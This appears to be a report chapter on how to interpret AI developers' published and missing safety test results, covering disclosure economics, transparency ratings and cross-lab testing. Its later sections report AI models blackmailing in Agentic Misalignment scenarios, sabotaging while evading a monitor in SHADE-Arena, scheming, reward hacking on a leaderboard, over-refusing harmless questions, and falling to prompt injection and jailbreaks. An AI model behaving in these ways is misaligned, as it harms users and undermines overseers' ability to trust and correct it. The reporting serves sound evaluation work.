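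The argument also assumes that everyone ranks products the same way on a single scale. Hotz and Xiao drop this assumption in a model of two firms whose products differ in quality and in a feature that is a matter of taste. When customers differ in how much they care about quality, revealing that a product is good can make the two products closer substitutes and start a price war. A firm with a good product may therefore withhold that information even if disclosure is free.

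Price wars are probably a minor reason for missing safety scores, but disagreement about which scores are better is a serious problem. A high virology score is bad news for someone worried about weapons but good news for a laboratory choosing a research assistant. If the score is missing, a reader who wants to assume the worst can't tell whether to assume a high score or a low one.

Harbaugh and To argue that boasting can make a seller look weak. In their model, buyers have some information of their own, such as a seller's reputation. Strong sellers can rely on that information, so the sellers who gain most from announcing that they passed a test are those who only just passed. Buyers may then take the announcement as a bad sign. Academic titles seem to fit this pattern. Among economics lecturers with doctorates in one US state, 29 of 70 at universities without doctoral programmes put a title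 such as "Dr" or "Professor" on their syllabi, compared with one of 124 at the more prestigious universities with doctoral programmes.

Sellers who pass a test may stay silent about it only if the test is easy. In Harbaugh and To's simplest example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and everyone may stay silent about passing if the pass mark is below 0.5. If the pass mark is higher, every seller who passes says so. For AI, this suggests that a respected developer's silence about a saturated test means little, since few readers doubt that its model would pass. Silence about a hard test that separates models is much more informative.

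### Choosing not to test

A developer can avoid a bad result by not running the test. Matthews and Postlewaite analysed this choice in 1985. Dranove and Jin summarise the problem for disclosure laws, saying that a duty to disclose may lead sellers to gather less information if gathering it is costly. Their example is a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish all the findings.

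In the five-point example, suppose a developer doesn't yet know its model's number, and a law requires it to publish the result of any test it runs. If it tests, the published number will be 3 on average. If it doesn't, buyers will know it has no result and will also assume 3. The developer gains nothing on average by testing, so even a small cost would deter it.

Testing is more attractive without the law, because a developer can hide bad results. In the earlier case, half of the developers have no result, and buyers estimate 2.57 for any model without a published result. A developer that tests can publish a 3, 4 or 5 and hide a 1 or 2, so buyers' estimate of its model will average (3 + 4 + 5 + 2.57 + 2.57) ÷ 5, or about 3.43. If it doesn't test, the estimate will be 2.57.

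The calculation leaves out other good reasons to test, such as finding faults before customers do, and assumes that the developer has no idea how the test will go. Staff who have used a model for weeks may well suspect the result, and a developer that expects a bad score has the most reason to avoid the test. A developer's statement that it didn't run a test is therefore weaker evidence of a problem than a hidden score, but it is still some evidence.

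### How people read silence in an experiment

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin tested unravelling in a laboratory game much like the five-point example. Their working paper of the same title (2015, revised 2018) gives the detailed results.

They paid 324 people, most of them undergraduates, to play 45 rounds each. In every round, a computer paired a sender with a receiver and showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number or skip reporting it. Senders could not lie, and receivers knew this. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of a half. Receivers earned more the more accurate their guess was, and senders earned more the higher it was. The sender earned 110 units of the game's currency if the guess was 5 and lost 29 if it was 1.

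In two versions of the game, players got no feedback after each round. They kept the same role throughout in one of these versions and switched roles at random in the other. In the third version, they switched roles and were told after every round what the secret number was, whether the sender had reported it, what the guess was and how much they themselves had earned.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
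|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average number when the sender was silent | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Receivers' average guess when the sender was silent | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

If the game had unravelled completely, senders would have reported every number above 1, and receivers would have guessed 1 when they saw nothing. Senders reported nearly all their 4s and 5s, but without feedback they hid more than half of their 2s. Hiding a 2 helped senders because receivers who saw nothing guessed above 2 on average. Receivers were suspicious of silence, since they guessed well below 3, but they still overestimated the hidden number by about half a point.

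Jin and colleagues asked the players afterwards how often senders had reported each number. In the two versions without feedback, receivers estimated that senders had reported 2s about 27% of the time, when the actual rate was about 42%. They thought senders hid middling numbers more often than they did, so they didn't realise how low the hidden numbers tended to be. Many of them had hidden low numbers themselves when playing as senders. Most individuals' guesses fitted either almost complete naivety or almost none, so the average combines two different groups.

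The error persisted when the experiment changed. Receivers did about as badly in a follow-up task with ten times the normal stakes. In a version with ten numbers, receivers guessed an average of 3.4 for silent senders, whose numbers actually averaged 2.6. Jin and colleagues also ran the game with 212 people at another university and found an overestimate of 0.45, compared with 0.48 for the same version in the main experiment.

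Feedback helped receivers guess more accurately. With it, their average guess in the first 15 rounds was 2.19, against a true average of 1.90, an overestimate of 0.29. In the last 15 rounds, their average guess was 1.50 and the true average was 1.46, an overestimate of 0.04. In the version with fixed roles and no feedback, the overestimate was 0.51 in the first 15 rounds and 0.59 in the last 15.

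General statistics about what had been reported and hidden did not improve players' guesses. After round 45, players in the versions with changing roles saw how often everyone in their session had reported and hidden each number, which was enough to work out the average hidden number. Their guesses over the next five rounds didn't change significantly and, if anything, went up. The samples were small, with 57 to 115 guesses in each group, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that a general warning about selective publication will make people read system cards more sceptically.

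Choosing an AI model is very different from playing a game with secret numbers, and professional buyers may be more careful than students. But sales data suggest that ordinary shoppers make the same mistake. Hotz and Xiao cite a study by Mathios, who found that sales of high-fat salad dressings fell sharply after a US law required nutrition labels. If shoppers had already assumed that unlabelled dressings were high in fat, they would have learned little from the labels.

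### Whether AI safety results meet the conditions

In the experiment, receivers knew that every sender had a number, and saw an empty space when the sender hid it. A system card usually has no such space, because it doesn't list the tests it leaves out. Its readers are in Dye's situation at best, and many won't think of the missing test at all. But readers have good reason to believe that a result exists if the developer published the test for its last model, promised it in its safety policy or mentioned that an outside body had run it.

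Readers also can't verify most published results, because outsiders seldom repeat the tests. Unravelling works because a developer that scored a 2 can't claim a 4. In AI, a developer may be able to come close to that without lying, by choosing a favourable test configuration or reporting the best of several versions. When a developer can turn a poor result into a decent one this way, a published score may be no better than a missing one.

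Buyers also don't always care about the harm that a test measures. Dranove and Jin list, among the assumptions behind unravelling, that customers will pay something for any improvement in quality. This is plausible for hallucinations, which waste the customer's own time, but much less so for help with biological weapons, where the victims would mostly be people who never bought the product. A customer might even prefer a model with weaker safeguards because it refuses fewer harmless requests. A developer that loses no sales by withholding a result has no commercial reason to publish it. For the most severe risks, this seems to me a bigger obstacle to unravelling than naive readers are.

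Jin and colleagues expect voluntary disclosure to work better when buyers get feedback from using a product, as with the crunchiness of cereal, than when they don't, as with the fat content of salad dressing. Users discover some faults in AI models through use, and they noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. But they rarely learn how a model would have scored on a missing test of dangerous abilities, and nobody should want to find out through an attack. Outsiders can supply some of this feedback by running the missing test themselves and publishing the score, noting that the developer did not report one.

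These differences mean that a missing AI safety result is usually weak evidence of a bad one. They also make a bad result easier to hide, so the weakness of this evidence shouldn't reassure readers.

### A procedure for reading a missing result

The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often developers omit bad results than good ones. Bayes' rule puts this as:

odds of a bad result after silence = odds before × (chance of silence if the result is bad ÷ chance of silence if it is good)

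Here a "bad result" includes one that the developer would have got if it had run the test. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance of a bad result at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If developers omit 60% of bad results and 20% of good ones, a missing result triples the odds and raises the chance to 43%. If hardly anyone publishes results for the test, and developers omit 96% of bad results and 80% of good ones, the chance rises only to 23%. Nobody has measured these rates for AI developers, but a reader can estimate roughly which case is closer by asking four questions.

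| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer run this test on earlier models? | It could easily have run it again, so the omission is more suspicious | It may never have run the test |
| Do rivals report it? | The test is practical, and customers can compare | Silence is normal and means little |
| Did the developer give a reason? | Check whether the reason applies to the score | Ask for one, and be more suspicious if there is no answer |
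| Does a law require the result? | Look for a redaction or an exemption, or suspect a breach | The developer was free to omit it |

A developer may have dropped an earlier test because it was saturated, meaning that models scored close to perfect on it. Readers can check this against the last published scores. Rivals' results are a better guide to what is missing when their models have similar abilities and uses, since a company that sells only a coding tool has less reason to test conversations about self-harm.

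A developer's reason for withholding a result deserves the most attention when it would justify withholding the test's method or questions but not the score. Some reasons are easy to check. For example, OpenAI dropped two image tests from the GPT-5.5 card as duplicates, and readers could look for the same harms in the remaining results. Legal duties also need a close look, because a law may require a developer to send a result to a regulator but not to publish it, or to publish the tests it ran but not to run any.

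Alder, the invented company with twelve results, reported that its last model agreed with users' false statements in 12% of conversations. Suppose its next system card leaves this score out. Also suppose that two rivals report a similar test, Alder gives no reason, and no law requires it to publish the result. This is close to the case where silence triples the odds of a bad score, so a reader who began at 20% should now put the chance at 43%. That isn't enough to accuse Alder of hiding anything, but a company that wants to use the model as a tutor should ask for the score or test the model with a few hundred false statements.

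If Alder replies that it no longer runs the test, the reader can lower their estimate a little, but not all the way back to 20%, because a company that scored 12% last time may have stopped testing to avoid learning its new score.

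## Comparing developers from what they publish

Suppose Alder's rival Birch reports that its chatbot gave unsafe replies to 1.2% of harmful requests. That is less than a third of Alder's 4.1%, but differences between the tests could explain the gap. Birch tested its live product, whose filters block half of the model's unsafe replies, while Alder switched its filters off. Without filters, Birch's failure rate would have been 2.4%. Each company also wrote its own prompts. If Alder's prompts draw out unsafe replies twice as often as Birch's, Birch's unfiltered model would fail on 4.8% of them, slightly worse than Alder's result.

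Readers of real system cards usually can't make these corrections, because the cards don't give the size of each effect.

### When two published scores can be ranked

To rank two developers' scores, a reader needs the test items, the grader, the safeguards and the effort setting to match.

Two developers' scores are comparable only if they come from the same questions in the same format. A shared test name doesn't guarantee this, as the two virology scores for o3 showed. Scores on a developer's private prompts can't be compared with rivals' scores, because rivals can't run those prompts. Even if they could run OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, the comparison would probably be unfair to OpenAI, because its own models' failures guided the choice of conversations.

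Graders differ because companies have different content policies. A reply that breaks Alder's rules on medical advice may be acceptable under Birch's, so both companies could grade the same reply correctly and record different results. For a fair comparison, one grader has to apply one set of rules to both models.

Safeguards should be on for both models or off for both. Effort settings are harder to match, because one company's "high" setting may use far more computation than another's. It makes sense to run both models at their maximum setting when testing a dangerous ability, and at their default setting when testing everyday behaviour. The number of attempts and the tools available also have to match.

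Even then, the gap between the scores has to be bigger than chance would produce. If each score has a margin of error of 3 points and the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points.

A reader can sometimes rank two models even when their tests don't match. If Birch had used easier prompts and kept its filters on, and its model had still failed more often than Alder's, the reader could conclude that Alder's model was safer on that harm. This works only when every mismatch favours the model that did worse.

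Developers rarely publish results that meet even the first condition. Stanford HAI found five published results for leading models across its nine safety tests. At least three were for Claude Opus 4.5, so at most two of the tests could have had published scores from more than one model. Readers who want matched scores mostly depend on outsiders who run the same tests on every model.

### Rules for missing scores

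Suppose the conditions do hold, and developer A publishes its scores on ten tests, on a scale where 100 is safest. They average 80. Developer B publishes only four of the ten, and these average 88.9, which is what a developer as safe as A could expect if it published its best four. The ranking depends on what the reader does about B's six gaps:

| Rule | B's average | Who comes first | Effect on B's choices |
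|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the gaps | 88.9 | B | B gains by hiding any score below the average of the others |
| Count each gap as zero | 35.6 | A | B never gains by hiding a score |
| Fill each gap with other developers' average, say 70 | 77.6 | A | B gains by hiding any score below 70 |
| Give the full range of possible averages | 35.6 to 95.6 | Neither | Readers can see how much is unknown |

The four published scores add up to 355.6. They only establish that B's average over all ten tests is between 35.6, if the six missing scores were all zero, and 95.6, if they were all 100. B is safer than A on average only if its missing scores average more than 74.1, because (800 − 355.6) ÷ 6 ≈ 74.1.

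Counting missing results as zero encourages disclosure, but it gives a poor estimate of safety, since hardly any model would score zero on six tests. It also makes the ranking depend on who chose the tests. If three of the ten tests use images and B's model reads only text, B loses points for tests it couldn't have run.

The range is the only one of these results that doesn't rely on a guess, but it is useful only when few scores are missing. If B had published nine scores with the same average of 88.9, its overall average would have been between 80.0 and 90.0, so it would have at least matched A whatever the tenth score was. With eight scores at that average, the range would have started at 71.1, and it would still have been uncertain which developer had the higher overall average.

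A reader can also compare A and B on only the four tests both published. If A averages 91 on those, it is ahead even on the tests B chose to show, which is good evidence for A. If A averages 85, the reader learns much less, because B may have picked the four tests on which it did best.

### Grades from the AI Safety Index

Ratings of AI companies avoid some of these problems because they cover how companies test and what they disclose, as well as any scores. Seven experts graded nine companies for the summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

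The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. Most of the evidence came from public material such as system cards, research papers, company policies, news reports and the results of outside safety tests. It preferred companies' own documents to second-hand accounts. It also sent each company a 35-question survey, and five of the nine answered.

The experts, who included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute converted the grades to numbers (4 for an A, 2 for a C, 0 for an F), averaged them for each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

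| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B− | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | B− | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | D | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | D | C− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− | D− |
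| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D− | F |

The risk assessment domain has six indicators. Three cover the company's own work: its tests of dangerous abilities, how openly it describes its methods for eliciting those abilities, and whether it runs controlled trials of how much a model helps people do harm. The others cover independent review of its tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. These indicators concern the quality of the testing, so a company can score well even if it reports that its model has dangerous abilities.

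The information sharing domain has no indicator for publishing safety test results. Two of its ten indicators concern publishing the instructions given to a model and its intended behaviour. Three cover reporting of serious incidents, openness about extreme risks and lobbying on safety laws. The other five concern voluntary cooperation, including whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could oppose such a ban and still publish every test it runs.

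The risk assessment grades are therefore the relevant ones for judging which company tests best. Anthropic leads overall, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ in risk assessment, and the institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead.

Small differences in the overall scores mean very little. If one of five experts grading a domain raises a company's grade by a single step, such as from C to C+, the company's overall score rises by about 0.01, which is the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, missing a C+ by only 0.02. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

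### Transparency scores and the fall from 58 to 40

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only what companies disclose. It uses 100 indicators, each worth one point, covering topics from the sources of training data to a model's energy use and the rules for its users. Only ten concern risks and the safeguards trained into the model, so a company's total score is a poor measure of how it reports safety tests.

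The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers wrote the other six from public documents, with an AI agent helping to search for information. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then challenge their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each.

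Counting a missing disclosure as zero makes sense here because the index measures disclosure. Wan and colleagues also made reasonable exceptions. A company generally still got the point if a contract forbade the disclosure and the company was clear about the restriction.

The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but roughly two-thirds of that fall disappears when the comparison covers only the nine companies that appeared in both editions. The paper gives exact changes for eight of the nine, which fell by just under six points on average. The ninth, AI21 Labs, fell slightly. The four companies that weren't in the 2024 edition averaged only about 21.5 in 2025.

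The indicators changed too. Of the 100, nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the other 36 from old ones. Some became stricter. For example, a company could get a point in 2024 for any clear description of several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

Some of the change may also come from who wrote the reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that wrote their own in 2025 averaged 54, while the others averaged 25. The gap is partly because writing a report lets a company reveal facts that outsiders couldn't find, and partly because more open companies are more willing to write one.

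Some companies did disclose less, however. Seven of the nine scored lower, with Meta falling from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. A few stopped giving information on indicators that hadn't changed. In 2024, for example, OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it didn't. These cases are better evidence of growing secrecy than the change in the average.

Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of their models' risks at release. Only IBM provided the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. Three companies published evidence that their safeguards worked, but outsiders could not reproduce any of it. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about ability than risk because good ability scores help sell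 a model, while risk results may invite lawsuits.

### A count of Chinese releases

In an October 2026 report, the research firm SemiAnalysis used a simpler measure, counting how many models from nine large Chinese developers had any published safety result. The Indian Express reported that the firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. The firm could match a safety result to a specific model for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine (1.1%) had that result available by launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813.

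A result counted only if it concerned a named model and a subject such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous abilities. A general statement that the developer had tested its model for safety didn't count. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together.

The percentage depends heavily on what counts as a release. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news report, SemiAnalysis didn't count a main model's results towards its other sizes and versions. If one developer releases a model in eight sizes and publishes tests of only the largest, it gets 12.5%, while a developer that publishes equally good tests of its only model gets 100%. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies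 by safety, because companies name their versions and sizes differently.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so we can't conclude from its count that Chinese companies disclose less. American companies have published system cards for some of their major launches, but a count of all their releases would include many minor versions. Under the same rule, the GPT-5.5 results that OpenAI treated as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro would not count as disclosure for GPT-5.5 Pro.

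The count is more convincing as a description of what customers can find out. Even if SemiAnalysis missed half of the published results, more than 90% of these releases would have no published results. Companies may well have tested many of the models privately, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges, but outsiders can't use those results.

### Linking each score to its test conditions

Every Eval Ever, launched in February 2026, is a public repository that collects test results in one standard format. Anyone can contribute, and its software converts results from several common testing programs. Each entry can record the prompt template, settings such as temperature, who ran the test and whether they had ties to the developer. Entries can also hold answers to individual questions as well as overall scores, which would let a reader check whether two developers used the same questions.

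*Evaluation Cards* builds on this repository, combining its results with descriptions of the tests and information about the models. One task is to match results for the same model, which sources may call "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". Another is to identify exactly what a score measured. For example, a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on MATH, a well-known mathematics test, is actually its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one version of the test, as published by the firm Artificial Analysis. Because the label "MATH" omits this detail, a reader could mistakenly compare the score with another model's score on the whole of MATH.

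The website then adds warnings or information to the results about whether anyone could repeat the test, how complete its documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with others. If two scores for the same model on the same test differ by more than 5%, the site flags the gap and lists the settings that differed, such as a higher temperature used by one tester.

The 5% rule doesn't account for the size of the test. On a test with 60 questions, three answers can produce a gap of five percentage points, so chance alone may trigger a warning, while a three-point gap on a test with several thousand questions could be real and not trigger one.

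The database has about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 tests, but it includes only results that someone recorded. It is most useful for public tests that outsiders have run. Developers were the only source of results for just 0.8% of pairings of a model with a safety test, compared with 15.1% of pairings with a test of AI agents. The low figure for safety tests isn't evidence that developers are especially open about safety, because their private safety tests would rarely appear in such a database.

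### Whether ratings measure documents instead of safety

Companies can improve a rating by writing better documents without making a model any safer. IBM scored 95 for transparency and Anthropic 46, but that doesn't mean IBM's model is twice as safe. Wan and colleagues found that almost all of IBM's disclosures copied the format of sample answers the researchers had supplied. This makes the answers easier to compare, but it also shows that a company can learn how to score well.

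The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't describe its good ones, because companies control what they disclose. It can't independently check individual companies' claims, and it assumes that their official reports are true.

The institute's grades offer a rough check on how far documentation and outcomes agree, because its current harms domain includes scores from outside safety tests, such as Stanford CRFM's. The three companies with the best grades for risk assessment also have the best grades for current harms. The grades match less well among the other companies. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got an F for risk assessment but a C− for current harms, while Meta got a D+ for risk assessment and a D− for current harms. The comparison is imperfect because the current harms domain also covers privacy, past incidents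 and military uses of AI, but it suggests that a company with thin documentation may have a model that behaves reasonably well.

Defenders of these ratings can reply that documentation is useful in itself. A buyer can ask an expert to examine a published test, and a journalist can later check whether the company kept a published promise. If a company publishes nothing, outsiders have to repeat its work or trust it. Ratings can also lead companies to disclose more. In the 2024 edition of the transparency index, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

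I think the objection is a good reason not to use these ratings to choose the safest model, but they are still useful for finding out which companies outsiders can check. A poor disclosure grade is a good reason to test a model before relying on it.

### Whether ratings punish candour

A developer that publishes an embarrassing result gives critics something to quote, which puts it at a disadvantage to a competitor that publishes nothing. If ratings add to that disadvantage, they will discourage the openness they are meant to reward.

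Some methods of comparison penalise developers for disclosing more. When a reader ignores missing scores, developer A loses to developer B only because A published the six results that B withheld. The SemiAnalysis percentage can have a similar effect, because a developer lowers its own figure by listing every size of its model as a separate release. A company can also avoid some ratings by refusing to take part. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to write reports for the 2025 transparency index and received no score, while Amazon took part and received a public score of 39.

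The two main ratings mostly avoid penalizing companies for publishing bad results. Wan and colleagues award a point for publishing a risk result, however bad it is. IBM's report included scores from 0.81 to 0.87 for seven kinds of harm, and it would have earned the same point with scores of 0.3. Wan and colleagues also scored six companies that hadn't written reports, so a company without a report avoided a score only if they left it out altogether. In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic has the best grades for information sharing and overall, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that openness lowers a company's ranking.

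An expert grader may still find more faults in a detailed report than in a vague one. This is a bigger problem for the AI Safety Index than for the transparency index, because its experts judge quality and choose their own weights. A company that describes its elicitation in full may be criticized for a weakness that nobody could have found in a competitor's two-sentence summary.

*Evaluation Cards* deals with the problem by giving no grades, pass marks or rankings. It shows readers which information is missing and leaves the judgement to them. This removes the penalty for a low rank, but it also removes some of the pressure on companies that publish little. A busy buyer may also not have time to study the details.

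A rating could keep most of that pressure by reporting coverage separately from performance. Developer A would then have ten of ten tests published and an average of 80, while B would have four of ten and an average of 88.9. B could no longer improve its position just by deleting a bad score, because its coverage would fall as its average rose. Someone would still have to decide which ten tests belong on the list, and a developer shouldn't make that decision alone.

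## Running the same tests on every developer's models

Having one tester run the same test on every developer's models removes much of what makes published scores hard to compare, because every model gets the same prompts and grader, and no developer can leave out its own bad score. But identical conditions can favour one developer's models, and outsiders can usually test only the models and settings that developers offer to the public.

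### Releasing the test as well as the score

A developer makes comparison much easier when it releases the test's prompts, grading instructions and code. Others can then check the developer's score, run the test on rival models and look for mistakes in the questions.

They can't do any of this with only a score. For instance, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and reported that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The result may be a better guide to the agents' everyday work than a public test. But outsiders can't repeat the simulation or find out how Claude would do on the same tasks.

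Anthropic has released some of its tests, including two mentioned in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). In SHADE-Arena, a model carries out a harmless task while trying to complete a harmful one without a second model noticing. Agentic Misalignment puts a model in invented situations where it could decide to do harm, for example by blackmailing someone. OpenAI has released the SimpleQA questions.

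A released test doesn't always work on other companies' models without changes. Anthropic had to modify the Agentic Misalignment scenarios to run them on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In that version, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, but Bowman and colleagues warn that these rates aren't comparable with those of the other models. Models that avoided the expected harm often did something else harmful, which the standard score didn't count. Bowman and colleagues therefore treat the test as proof that a model will behave this way under certain prompts, and advise against using it to rank models.

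Publication also lets developers train on the questions, whether or not they mean to. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, limits this problem by publishing only part of its *Fortress* test. The test has more than 1,010 prompts that try to get a model to help with weapons, political violence or crime, and only 500 are public. If a model does much better on the public half, it may have learned those prompts. A small gap is weak evidence of this, because chance alone can easily produce a gap of four points when a model fails on about 12% of prompts in each half. The comparison also requires the halves to be equally hard.

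Scale AI also pairs every harmful prompt with a similar harmless one and reports how often the model refuses the harmless prompts. This would expose a model trained to refuse anything resembling the public prompts.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company also ran these tests on its own models for comparison. They used the same interfaces as outside software developers, but each company relaxed some of the filters around its models that would have interfered with the tests. Both published their results on 27 August.

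| Test | Tester | Main result | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 | The test can't separate these models |
| Jailbreaks: 60 questions, each in about 20 variations | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models | OpenAI put most of the gap down to autograder errors |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | The Claude models declined as many as 70%, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made up more | All the models do very well when they can search the web |
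| Scheming: 13 scenarios, 100 runs of each | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates | OpenAI had designed most scenarios to defeat its own smaller models |
| Help with harmful requests in simulated conversations | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily than the Claude models or o3 | A Claude model did the grading |
| Refusing harmless requests in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | o3 did so in about 4% of conversations, Sonnet 4 in under 1% | The scenarios are far from ordinary use |

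Each company reported some results that favoured the other. OpenAI found that the Claude models were the best at obeying the system's instructions when a user tried to override them. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but found o4-mini worse than the Claude models on some measures, such as cooperation with misuse.

A rival's good score on a developer's own test is weaker evidence than it appears, because developers build tests around their own models' failures. OpenAI's conversations about conflicting instructions came from human testers who had looked for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models. OpenAI then replayed the same messages to Claude, which may have had different weaknesses that nobody was looking for. Anthropic similarly designed Agentic Misalignment with Claude's known problems in mind.

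Unfamiliar testing software can distort the comparison in either direction. Anthropic had built its software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of all conversations. In SHADE-Arena, the Claude models succeeded at sabotage much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of this difference to how well each model could use their software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. A model that can't use its tools properly may look safer than it is, because it also fails at the harmful tasks.

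OpenAI had a similar difficulty with its maths tutor test. Companies that build on OpenAI's models can put their rules in a separate "developer message", which Claude doesn't have. OpenAI left this message out to keep the comparison fair. With the message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75, so the comparison understated how well these models would do in products that use it.

Even Anthropic's own methods gave different results for o3. The model often matched or beat Anthropic's best models when an automated auditor worked through prepared situations. Anthropic also had a different auditor investigate each model freely, 50 times per model, and in those tests o3 was no better than the Claude 4 models. Someone who saw only one of these results would have misjudged how firmly Anthropic had established o3's lead.

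Neither company claimed to have produced a ranking. OpenAI said it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because each company had better access to its own models and knew them better. Bowman and colleagues gave similar reasons for offering only broad impressions. They couldn't run tests that required the models' private reasoning, and they left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with their software.

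The exercise gave each company less control over what was published about its models. Anthropic published examples of GPT-4.1 giving advice on attacks, and OpenAI published Claude's high refusal rates. But each company still chose which tests to run, and the two exchanged results before publication, mainly to catch misunderstandings. The results also became outdated quickly, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the reports came out.

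It isn't clear whether the companies have repeated the exercise. Bowman and colleagues expected joint work to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes so much organisation, and thought that releasing tests for anyone to use would scale better. A dispute over terms of use may also have discouraged a repeat. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access over the dispute soon after the exercise.

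### Independent leaderboards

Outside organisations also compare models without waiting for developers to cooperate. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. It covers 17 tests on subjects from ideological bias to reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to get a high score without doing the task). The results below come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

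| Test | Among the lowest failure rates | Among the highest failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% | Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| Prompt injection, 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% | Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |

If Gray Swan weights all 25 reward-hacking scenarios equally, each one contributes up to four percentage points. The 3.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could therefore come from a single scenario. A few scenarios can't account for Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of 62.8%, which means that it cheated in at least 16 of the 25.

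UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* suggests that the prompt injection figures are the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. If the attacks were independent and equally strong, Nemotron's 94.3% would correspond to about 17% per attack, and Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% to about 0.16%. Nemotron's rate is 41 times Argon's over 15 attacks, but would be more than 100 times Argon's for a single attack. Readers therefore need to know whether a ratio in a headline is for one attack or for 15.

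The table also shows why a leaderboard is a poor way to decide which company is safest. Google has the best result on prompt injection and one of the worst on reward hacking. These results come from different models, so customers have to look up the one they intend to use.

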